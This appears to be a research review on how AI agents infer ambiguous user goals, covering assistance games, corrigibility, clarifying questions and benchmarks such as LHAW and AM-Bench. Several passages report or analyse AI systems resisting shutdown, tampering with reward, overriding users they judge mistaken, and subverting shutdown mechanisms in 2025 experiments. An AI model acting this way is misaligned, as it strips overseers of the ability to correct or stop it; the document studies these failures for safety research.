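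### Learning what a signal means

An agent can learn a person's goal from her actions only if it knows how those actions depend on the goal. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the person and the agent work this out over repeated rounds. In each round, the person has a new goal and takes an action. The agent sees the action, responds, and then sees the reward that both receive.

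Their algorithms guarantee that the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The total shortfall from that level grows as T^(3/4) over T rounds, or as √T if the two start with a shared codebook. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without the codebook and 0.01 with it. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share than 63% unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

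These are the first efficient algorithms with such guarantees for repeated assistance games. But the person has to follow an algorithm too, which few users would do. The assistant also has to see the true reward after every round, which removes much of the difficulty that comes from a hidden intended reward.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how an agent can misinterpret someone even when its model of how she would act alone is accurate. A person and a robot each have one more block to add to a structure. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the person acts as if she were alone. If she wants A, she will certainly place her block at the side, but if she wants B, she does so only half the time. When she places it there, the robot's probability for A rises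 from b to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If b started at 0.2, it rises only to 0.33, so the robot still judges B more likely and puts its own block on top. If she placed her block on top instead, she would rule A out. So whenever b starts below one third, she can't get shape A whatever she does.

The remedy is a robot that expects the person to anticipate its response. If she wants B and knows how the robot interprets her actions, she would place her block on top, since that leaves no doubt. If she places it at the side instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants A, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible strategy if every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. Finding that strategy takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal.

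They tested this only in a simulation of the block task, with no human participants. A person who wanted B and put her block at the side without thinking about signals would now get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. That is true for someone who has learned how the robot interprets her actions, but it helps a first-time user less.

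### When the agent has learned all it expects to learn

The table of error rates points to the best-known objection to assistance games, which MIRI calls the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it expects to learn from people. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute between MIRI and Russell's research centre, describes a hypothetical AI that wants to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so it could use people's advice on that and still disregard their protests about the paperclips.

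Deference can also end earlier if the agent has another way to learn what the user wants. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, the original paper on the off-switch game pointed out that an agent might disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. Suppose the user errs 10% of the time, and the agent can infer her wishes from her files with an error rate of 5%. Proposing deletion is then worth 6 − 2.6 = 3.4, while deciding from the files is worth 6 − 1.3 = 4.7, so the agent does better to decide from the files without consulting her.

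Defenders can reply that this is what a good assistant should do. If the agent has correctly learned what someone wants, letting her overrule it by mistake only harms her. And an agent that knows preferences can change never finishes learning. On this view, the objection matters mainly when the agent has become certain of something false. But an off switch is meant for those cases, so a guarantee that fails in them is of limited use as a safeguard.

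Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which a programming error has this effect. Errors in the set of reward functions that the agent considers can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. The reports example shows how. Suppose a programmer enters +5 instead of −50 as the value of deletion to a user who wants archiving. The agent then believes that deletion is worth either 10 or 5. It is still unsure what she wants, but every possibility it considers favours deletion, so it can only interpret "stop" as a mistake. (An agent whose list of possible tasks omits the right one has a similar problem.)

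Developers can't protect themselves simply by making the agent less certain. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that too much uncertainty about the reward makes a system underperform. An agent that doubted everything would ask for approval of each file separately, and its users might soon start approving without looking. Carey recommends looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works, rather than that an entire prior distribution is correct.

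### Inconsistent people and incomplete preferences

Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents that each learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices she made between pairs of options. Agents that kept only a single best estimate of her preferences never deferred to her, while those that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. If each message to the person carries a penalty, an agent that is certain never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. This follows from the last row of the earlier table, where proposing and deleting are both worth 10, so any penalty for messaging makes deleting the better choice.

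A person can also look inconsistent without making mistakes. Suppose she cares about both disk space and keeping records. Deletion scores 8 for space and 0 for records, while archiving scores 3 and 6. If she gives space a weight of w and records a weight of 1 − w, she prefers deletion when w is above about 0.55. If w drifts between 0.5 and 0.6, she will choose deletion on some days and archiving on others.

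An agent that assumes she has one fixed ranking will treat these reversals as errors, and if it is also certain of that ranking, it will override her. Benavoli and colleagues attribute this problem to how developers collect preferences, because people who compare two answers from a language model usually have to pick one. They propose letting people say that they can't rank the options, and having the agent learn a separate utility for each concern. The agent then rules out an option only if another is better on every concern.

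Under that rule, an agent never rules out deferring to a rational person. This result is weaker than the original because the rule may not exclude acting at once either, and the theory then doesn't determine which option the agent chooses. Benavoli and colleagues also expect such agents to defer more often, since several utilities are harder to estimate than one.

### Building deference in

The alternative is to make the agent "corrigible", meaning willing to accept correction from the people in charge, whatever it believes about the user's goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) first shows that an agent that only maximises expected reward can fail to be corrigible. In the paper's setting, shutting down earns zero forever, some states that people consider catastrophic earn a small positive reward, and tampering can earn more than twice the normal maximum. The agent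 therefore prefers a catastrophe to being off, and prefers tampering with its reward to either. The paper's solution is to give deference and other safety properties their own objectives, which rank above the task.

Benavoli and colleagues explain why obeying a shutdown command has to rank strictly above finishing tasks. If an agent gets 100 points for obeying and 10 for each task it finishes, then with 11 tasks left it earns more by ignoring the command. A larger bonus for obeying only raises the number of remaining tasks needed to outweigh it. In a lexicographic order, the agent first compares its options by whether they obey the command, and considers the tasks only to break ties. Its preference for being on or off also has to depend on what the person said. An agent that always valued being off would try to get itself switched off, and one that always valued being on would resist shutdown.

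Ranking rules in a strict order works badly when the rules are vague or uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an agent that ranked "do not kill" above everything else could never drive. "Shut down when told" is much clearer, and developers can prepare for what happens after a shutdown, as airlines do by having a pilot ready when the autopilot disengages.

Developers can also train deference directly. *The Veto Variable* describes an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown would plausibly make deference a stable habit. It is not known whether the habit would hold in situations unlike those in training. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models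 resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message.

Built-in deference protects a user more reliably if she notices a problem in time, because it does not depend on what the agent believes about her goal. But it gives the agent no reason to check with her first. If she is asleep when the agent starts on the old reports, she can't tell it to stop, and whether it deletes them still depends on how it interpreted "clean up".

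## When and what to ask

The value of information, a concept from decision theory, gives an agent a reason to check with the user before it starts. It is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns something before it acts.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the agent can ask a question q with possible answers o. The value of the question is

$$\mathrm{VOI}(q) = \sum_o P(o \mid q)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r(a,g)\mid o\big] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r(a,g)\big]$$

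The first term is the agent's expected score if it asks and then picks the best action given the answer. The second is its highest expected score without asking. Asking is worthwhile if the difference exceeds the penalty for interrupting the user and waiting for her reply.

In the reports example, the best action without asking is to archive, which is worth 6.4. If the user says which reading she meant, the agent scores 10 either way, so the question is worth up to 3.6. All of that value comes from users who want deletion, since the agent would have archived for the others anyway. Errors reduce the value, as they do when the agent proposes a deletion. If the agent ends up with the wrong answer 10% of the time, the question is worth 0.84.

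The CUP planner chose its questions using a different measure, information gain, which is the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's belief. The table compares the two measures for a question that reveals exactly what the user wants.

| Probability that the user wants deletion | Information gain in bits | Best action without asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | Archive | 3.0 |
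| 0.6 | 0.97 | Archive | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | Archive | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | Delete | 0.6 |

At a probability of 0.9, the answer carries less than half as much information as at 0.5, but it is worth almost twice as much. With a penalty of 1 point for asking, the agent should ask whenever the probability is between about 0.17 and 0.98. A fixed threshold on uncertainty, like the one in Matsnev's method, can't produce the right range for every set of payoffs.

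A question can also be informative without helping the agent decide what to do. Suppose the agent asks whether colleagues still read the reports, and there is a two-thirds chance that they don't. If they don't, the probability that the user wants the reports deleted rises to 0.85, and if they do, it falls to 0.1. The expected information gain is 0.41 bits. But deleting is better than archiving only when that probability is above 0.91, so the agent archives after either answer. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between informative and useful questions to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard, and illustrates it with a choice between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the traveller prefers reveals something about her but doesn't help choose a flight, whereas asking when she has to arrive does.

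### Questions that split the possibilities

Many methods use information gain all the same, because it doesn't require anyone to write down payoffs. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, assume that every solution compatible with the request is equally likely. If H is the set of those solutions and H_a is the subset for which the answer would be a, the expected entropy after the answer is

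$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_a |H_a|\,\log |H_a|$$

For a given number of possible answers, a question yields the most information on average when the answers divide the solutions into subsets of equal size. With 16 solutions, a yes-or-no question that splits them eight and eight yields 1 bit, while one that separates a single solution from the other fifteen yields only 0.34 bits.

Their method runs as follows:

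1. The model writes a sample of solutions that fit the request so far.
2. It writes several candidate questions.
3. It works out the answer to each question for each solution. (For code, the software simply runs the candidate programs.)
4. The software picks the question whose answers have the highest entropy across the sample.
5. The user replies, and the reply becomes part of the request.

The method is based on the idea that models are better at producing solutions than at judging questions. In an animal guessing game, with 20 sampled animals and five candidate questions per turn, it beat both asking the model for one question and asking it to pick the best of five. It also did much better than a version that weighted the sampled animals by the model's probabilities, which suggests that those probabilities predict poorly which animal a particular player has in mind.

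On programming tasks, the questions were test cases for the user to confirm or complete, and the method again produced more correct programs. All the models were old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and the advantage shrank for the more capable ones, so current models may gain little from the method.

The method also depends on which solutions the model samples. If all the sampled plans delete the reports, then "Should I delete or archive them?" has the same answer under every plan, so its estimated gain is zero. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that asking for "diverse and representative" solutions made the samples more varied, which may help. They leave open how an agent should decide whether a task is ambiguous and when it has asked enough.

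### Training on information and training on results

Sampling solutions before every question takes a lot of computation. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, instead trained a small model, the clarifier, to produce informative questions directly. It watches a customer-service agent at work and, after each tool call, either asks the user something or stays silent. Its reward is

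$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\Big]$$

where G* is a written description of the user's true goal, L is its length in tokens, x is the record so far, and Q and A are the question and answer. A question earns reward if the exchange makes the true goal more probable to the model. Silence earns zero, so a distracting question can score worse than silence. The simulated user revealed details only in response to specific questions, because a more forthcoming one would have rewarded vague questions too.

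Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6% without the clarifier to 27.3% with it, and each task took 0.3 more steps. A larger, untrained clarifier asked about twice as often and slightly lowered success. Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 points, compared with 1.4 points on the retail tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, so 5.4 points is fewer than three more successes per agent on average. Still, all five agents improved in both domains, even though the clarifier had trained only on retail tasks.

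CLEAT rewards questions for improving the result. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, the system runs some continuations in which the agent first asks a particular question and others in which the agent chooses what to do next, which may include asking a question. The estimated value of the particular question is the average score of the first group minus that of the second. A small model called the controller learns to predict this value, and the finished agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

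Classical value of information assumes that the agent uses the answer as well as possible. CLEAT measures what the agent in training does with the answer, so a question has no value to an agent that ignores the reply. The estimates also have to change during training because the agent gets better at using answers and at managing without them.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with a small model, Qwen3-4B, in ten settings, and it had the highest average score in all of them. On travel planning, it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative, but some other margins were smaller than the variation between training runs. When information gain, rather than predicted value, guided which questions to try during training, scores were lower in all six settings tested. For airline and telecom customer service, scores were even lower than with no guidance, by 3.3 and 2.0 points,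 possibly because informative questions used up turns that the agent needed for the work.

The training requires replaying one conversation many times with the same hidden goal, which is easy with a simulated user but hardly possible with a real one.

### LHAW: removing information from working tasks

To measure whether agents ask when they should, researchers need tasks known to lack important information. *LHAW* makes them from complete tasks. A language model marks the pieces of information in the instructions and rates each on how badly a wrong value would damage the result (criticality) and how easily an agent could work it out (guessability). Each piece's priority is criticality × (1 − guessability). For the published benchmark, the model then deletes one or two pieces. It can also replace them with vague wording, which can be harder for agents because a phrase such as "the file" can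 lead them to guess confidently when they might have asked about a missing detail.

The ratings are only predictions, so agents then attempt each altered task several times, and the results decide its class:

- "Outcome-critical" tasks fail in every attempt.
- "Divergent" tasks succeed in some attempts, with varying results.
- "Benign" tasks succeed every time, because agents reliably infer what is missing.
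- "New task" covers cases in which all attempts reach the same wrong result, and a judging model finds that this result completes the task as now worded.

Removing a detail from a task can leave a request that still seems complete. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", for example, agents will do the second task perfectly. The benchmark leaves out the 18 of 233 altered office tasks that were like this, which makes sense for a test of whether agents notice gaps. But a real user who forgot to mention the age limit would get the wrong list without being asked about it or seeing any sign of a problem. The benchmark's scores therefore exclude the kind of misreading that agents are least likely to catch.

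The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, averaged over models from late 2025. In the last column, the agents could question a simulated user who knew the deleted information.

| Tasks | Complete instructions | Information removed | Information removed, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Simulated office (TheAgentCompany) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
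| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

On the outcome-critical tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 14% to 70%. On software repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts and improved by 22 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and did not improve, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in nearly all its attempts at the tool-use tasks but still solved only 74% of them, compared with 100% when the instructions were complete. LHAW suggests that the quality of the questions may partly explain the shortfall, since agents often combined several questions into one.

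### When an answer comes too late

LHAW's agents chose when to ask. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 of its tasks and controlled the timing themselves, by inserting the missing information at a set point in the run. They expected its value to fall as the agent commits itself:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(t) \le \mathrm{VOI}(0)\,\big(1 - C(t)\big)$$

Here C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing information, assuming the agent can't undo them. In the reports example, C reaches 1 once the agent has deleted the files, and an answer then has no value. Information about the goal should lose value quickly because it affects almost every action, while information about inputs, such as which file to use, affects fewer.

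The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. Each row covers 18 to 28 combinations of task and model.

| Missing information | Given at the start | At 10% of the run | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, tool use | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, software repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
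| Input, software repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the tool-use tasks, information about the goal lost most of its value after the first tenth of the run, while information about inputs kept a small benefit until about halfway. In the software tasks, information about the goal raised success from 0.46 to 0.71 even when it arrived 90% of the way through the run. The difference is probably that a coding agent can usually rewrite its changes. The software results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

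When agents could choose when to ask, they asked late. In 300 runs on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. But an agent that asks at the very start may ask about something it could have found in the files.

### Which missing facts matter

Some kinds of missing information hurt software repair agents more than others. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) sorted the information in bug reports into six categories. When they rewrote real reports to omit some of these categories, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then estimated each category's contribution with Shapley values, which average the difference a category makes to predicted success over all combinations of the others. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure contributed most (0.183), followed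 by details of how to implement the fix (0.098). Descriptions of the expected behaviour contributed less (0.057). The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap, but error messages plausibly help most, since they often point to the faulty file.

The user also has to be able to answer the question. Someone who reports a bug can paste an error message but is unlikely to know in what order the program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model to ask about the categories with the highest estimated contribution and to prefer answerable questions, meaning those whose answers appeared in the original report. With its questions, the agent solved 36.8% of tasks, compared with 22.4% without any questions and 41.6% with the full report. GPT-5's questions led to a similar rate, 35.6%, but it asked 5.1 per task, compared with the small model's 3.0.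 When training did not reward answerability, success fell to 24.4%, only two percentage points higher than with no questions.

### Ask2Decide: facts that change the plan

The newest of these tests puts an exact value on each missing fact. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, and an operator knows facts that the records lack. Optimisation software then calculates how much each fact h matters:

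$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell_{\text{without }h}(x),\ \ell_{\text{with }h}(x)\}$$

The loss ℓ of a plan x is 0 if the plan is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. Δ is the largest loss the safest plan can have when the agent doesn't know whether h holds. In the reports example, the same calculation gives 6 points, because archiving is the safest action and falls 6 points short if the user wanted deletion. Multiplying by the 0.6 probability that the user wanted deletion gives 3.6 points, which is what the question was worth. Δ leaves out the probabilities, so it measures how much knowing a fact could be worth in the worse case.

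Many of the facts that matter have a "twin", a similar fact that changes nothing. In one task, where two vehicles collect passengers, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't. Some facts matter only in combination with others. A 25-minute limit on rides makes no difference to an agent that has just the records, but it has a Δ of 0.141 once the agent knows everything else. An agent that valued each question separately would see no reason to ask about the limit.

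Tang and colleagues told the agents that their first plan would be carried out, so they should ask before submitting it.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans nobody could carry out | Average loss | Average loss with all facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
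| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

When all the facts were supplied, only 5% to 28% of the plans were impossible to carry out, so most of the failures came from missing information. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins, so they chose their questions only slightly better than if they had ignored the plan. This small preference disappeared on the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions, more than on the smaller tasks, but still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

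One rule of the test makes these figures worse than they would be in ordinary work. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so "Is anything different today?" gets no useful reply. Without the rule, a single question could reveal every fact, but a real dispatcher would probably answer such a general question by mentioning the vehicle that has to be back early.

The study also compared simulated operators with people, using 19 participants who played the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. Often the participants said only that the plan was wrong. Tests with such simulated users, including LHAW's, may therefore overstate how well agents recover from a misreading. In this experiment, however, the final plans were about equally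 good: 7.6% were impossible to carry out after talking to people and 6.1% after talking to the simulated user. But the participants had the relevant facts in front of them, and real users may not think of those facts.

### Why training may discourage questions

GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, even though its instructions recommended asking. Researchers have suggested several ways in which training could produce such behaviour.

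One possible reason models ask too little is that raters judge single replies, a practice Laidlaw and colleagues criticised in their case for assistance games. Suppose ten raters consider "clean up the old reports", and six of them want deletion. A reply that deletes the reports immediately satisfies six people, while a question has not yet satisfied anybody. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) changes what the rating measures. Simulated users answer the question, then rate the reply by whether the final output is what they meant. The question would then satisfy all ten. If all ten had wanted deletion, the two replies would tie, and the method resolves ties in favour of the direct answer so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly. This removes the incentive to answer without asking, but it doesn't establish how much of the under-asking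 in current models comes from single-reply ratings.

Scores that reward guesses create a similar incentive. If a test gives 1 point for a correct result and 0 for anything else, and nobody is there to reply, a guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average and a question earns 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance beats asking. To make asking the better choice at 60%, the test would have to deduct more than 1.5 points for a wrong result. There is little direct evidence that this incentive shapes how often models ask. The closest evidence comes from the methods that Huang and colleagues compared with CLEAT. Training on final results alone raised the travel-planning score from 26.7% to 42.3%, but the model's accuracy at judging whether a request needed a question rose only from 65.7% to 66.1%. The simulated users in that training did reply, so the result shows only that rewarding good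 outcomes doesn't by itself teach a model when to ask.

Training tasks are also mostly complete. When the instructions contain everything, asking a question takes time and gains nothing, so the best policy is never to ask. Deng and colleagues note that developers train language models mainly to answer questions, and Kobalczyk and colleagues suspect that clarifying questions are rare in training text. Neither paper tests the idea, but other results are relevant. In the CLEAT experiments, training on demonstrations raised accuracy at judging when to ask from 65.7% to 77.5%, as one would expect if models had seen too few examples. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also began by training on examples, but this raised their software repair agent's success only from 22.4% to 24.2%. The larger gain came later, when they rewarded relevant and answerable questions, so examples may be enough to teach a model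 that it should ask but not what to ask.

### Asking too much

Other models ask too often. GPT-5.2 asked the user something in 97% of its attempts at LHAW's tool-use tasks, including many that it could have solved alone. On the benign tasks, its success fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask, though the difference is only two tasks. As Deng and colleagues allowed more questions, success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or declined. They suggest that unnecessary exchanges clutter the record and distract the agent.

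How much an agent asks also depends on what it believes about the user's time. LHAW tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tool-use tasks with different notes about the user. With no note, it asked 186 questions over 300 runs, and being able to ask raised its average progress on the tasks by 23.3 points. When the note said that the user was busy and that the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. When the note said that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The increase from 186 to 266 questions added only 2.3 points, about a quarter as much per question as the increase from 124 to 186.

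## Acting without an answer: assumptions, limits and reversible steps

Asking the user what she meant by "clean up the old reports" helps only if someone answers. If she has gone home for the night, the agent can act on the most likely interpretation, weigh the possible interpretations against each other, take a step that she can undo in the morning, or do nothing until she returns.

### Rules for choosing between readings

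In the table below, each column corresponds to a rule, and the agent picks the action with the highest score in that column.

| Action | Score if the likeliest reading is right | Average over both readings | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −14 | −50 |
| Archive | 4 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that acts on the most likely interpretation deletes the reports, while one that chooses the option with the best average or worst-case outcome archives them. Archiving is better than doing nothing under both interpretations, so stopping would waste the night. If the archive were full and the agent could only delete the reports or do nothing, doing nothing would have the better average and worst-case outcomes.

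Following the most likely reading takes the least knowledge, because the agent only has to know which reading that is. It works well when a mistake would be about equally bad under every reading. Averaging across readings requires a score for each action under each reading and reasonably accurate probabilities, which language models often lack.

The worst-case rule, which inverse reward design applies to a sample of possible rewards, doesn't require probabilities. But it makes the agent archive even when it is 99% sure that the user wants deletion, which gives up more than 5 points per request on average.

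The worst-case rule also depends heavily on which readings the agent includes. "Clean up" could mean "correct the formatting", and a user who meant that might value finding her reports archived at −5. If the agent adds this reading with a probability of 0.001, the average for archiving barely moves, from 6.40 to 6.39, but the worst case falls from 4 to −5, and the agent now does nothing. An agent that can imagine enough readings will find an objection to every action, so in practice it needs to ignore readings whose probability is below some cut-off.

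### Quantilisation and side-effect penalties

Some methods limit the damage from a wrong goal without listing the possible goals. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed quantilisation in 2016. The agent starts from a base distribution γ of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the ways careful office workers handle similar requests. It ranks those actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, so for any harm c that is never negative,

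$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

Suppose 10% of office workers would delete the reports, 70% would archive them and 20% would leave them alone, and the proxy reward is disk space freed. An agent that maximises the proxy always deletes. With q = 0.5, a quantiliser deletes 20% of the time and archives 80% of the time. Its average score is 2.3, compared with −14 for the maximiser.

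That is still below the 3.1 the agent would score by imitating the office workers, because this proxy favours the wrong action. When the proxy is right and the user does want deletion, the quantiliser scores 5.2 and the maximiser 10. The guarantee also weakens over long runs if the agent quantilises each step separately. With q = 0.5 and ten steps, the bound on harm is 1,024 times the base level.

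A side-effect penalty lowers the score of actions that change what is possible afterwards. In one version, attainable utility preservation, the agent maximises

$$r(s,a) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

where Q_i measures how well the agent could still pursue some other goal i after an action, ∅ stands for doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Let the only other goal be opening an old report, with a value of 1 if the agent does nothing, 0.9 after archiving and 0 after deletion. If deletion frees 10 gigabytes and archiving frees 8, the scores are 10 − λ and 8 − 0.1λ. The agent archives when λ is between about 2.2 and 80, and does nothing when it is higher.

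So the agent makes the safer choice without a belief about what the user wants. But the penalty treats the effect she asked for like any other. If she had written "permanently delete the old reports", an agent with λ = 5 would still archive them. Someone also has to choose the other goals, and an agent whose list leaves out opening old reports would not count deleting them as harmful.

### Reversible steps and stated assumptions

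Archiving also lets the agent delete the files later, an advantage the original payoffs leave out. Suppose half of the users who wanted deletion notice the archive in the morning and ask for the files to be deleted, and a day's delay reduces the value of deletion from 10 to 9. Archiving is then worth 0.6 × (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4) + 0.4 × 10 = 7.9 instead of 6.4.

A step counts as reversible only if someone notices the mistake while there is time to reverse it. For example, the agent could move the reports to a bin that empties after 30 days. Suppose this is worth 8 to a user who wants the reports deleted, 8 to a user who wants them kept and restores them in time, and −50 to a user who wants them kept but notices too late. If a fraction n of the users who want the reports kept notice in time, the bin is worth 23.2n − 15.2 on average. It beats archiving only if n is above 0.93.

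An agent that acts without an answer can state its assumption so that the user has a chance to object. If it writes "I moved the reports to the bin, which empties in 30 days", the user knows how it interpreted her request and how long she has to reverse the move. This does little good if she never reads the message or if the agent has already done something permanent.

Some evidence on stated assumptions comes from research agents, which search the literature and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected conversations between three junior researchers and such an agent. In 176 cases, a later version of a question added information missing from the first. This was most often the scope, such as a period, place or population (45% of cases), or a precise technical term (37%). The team then removed the same kinds of detail from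 benchmark questions and gave three agents both the original and the shortened versions.

When the scope or the right term was missing, the reports covered significantly less of what the original question asked for in most combinations of agent and benchmark. Their citations were about as accurate as before, so checking the references would not reveal that a report had answered a different question from the one the reader meant to ask.

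Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, their reports lost more quality than those from agents that showed no sign of noticing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents recognise a gap mainly when the question is especially unclear, which would make any guess worse. The comparison therefore shows that stating a wrong assumption doesn't make up for it, but not that stating an assumption does harm. A reader who sees the assumption can at least ask again, a benefit the experiment did not measure.

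### AM-Bench: unclear goals and unclear limits

In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues compared how agents act on complete, ambiguous and incomplete instructions. The experimenters never replied to questions, so the results show what agents do without an answer. They ran all seven versions of each of the 48 tasks three times with every pairing of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

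They scored completion (whether the agent finished the intended task) separately from compliance (whether it kept within the intended constraints). The table gives percentages of runs.

| Instructions | Completed | Complied | Both | Agent asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
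| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

On average, unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance by 73.0 points. Unclear context lowered completion by 51.3 points and increased token use the most, by about 62% compared with complete instructions, plausibly because the agents had to find and compare possible sources.

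Agents asked questions most often when the goal was missing and least often when constraints were missing. This is probably because an agent gets stuck if it doesn't know what to produce, but can finish the job without noticing that a constraint is missing. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the agent's average result under complete instructions. The success rate rose by 24.1 points for missing goals but only 3.2 points for missing constraints. This estimate is generous, since it assumes that the answer supplies all the missing information and ignores any violation that occurred before the agent asked.

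GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on tasks with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth of the five models when the instructions were incomplete. How often agents asked for clarification depended more on the harness than on the model. They asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks with a harness called NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

#### Is the compliance score fair?

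The agents were graded on limits they hadn't been told about, and some of the instructions encouraged them to cross those limits. In the complete version of a task about scheduling a customer meeting, the request forbids opening protected profiles and "validation packets", and the description of the packet tool warns that it exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warning. It also tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful" before it finishes, so an agent that opens the packet is following its instructions.

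The success rate of zero is still useful evidence about outcomes, because leaked credentials harm their owner just as much whether or not she stated the limit. When the agents knew the limits, they kept to them in 98.7% of runs, so writing constraints down is worthwhile.

The ambiguous version is a somewhat fairer test. It keeps a ban on "clearly credential-bearing or secret material" and leaves the agent to decide whether it needs the protected profile. But it also describes the packet as used to complete the final submission. A cautious agent might ask about this conflict, but the agents asked in only 5.8% of runs with ambiguous constraints.

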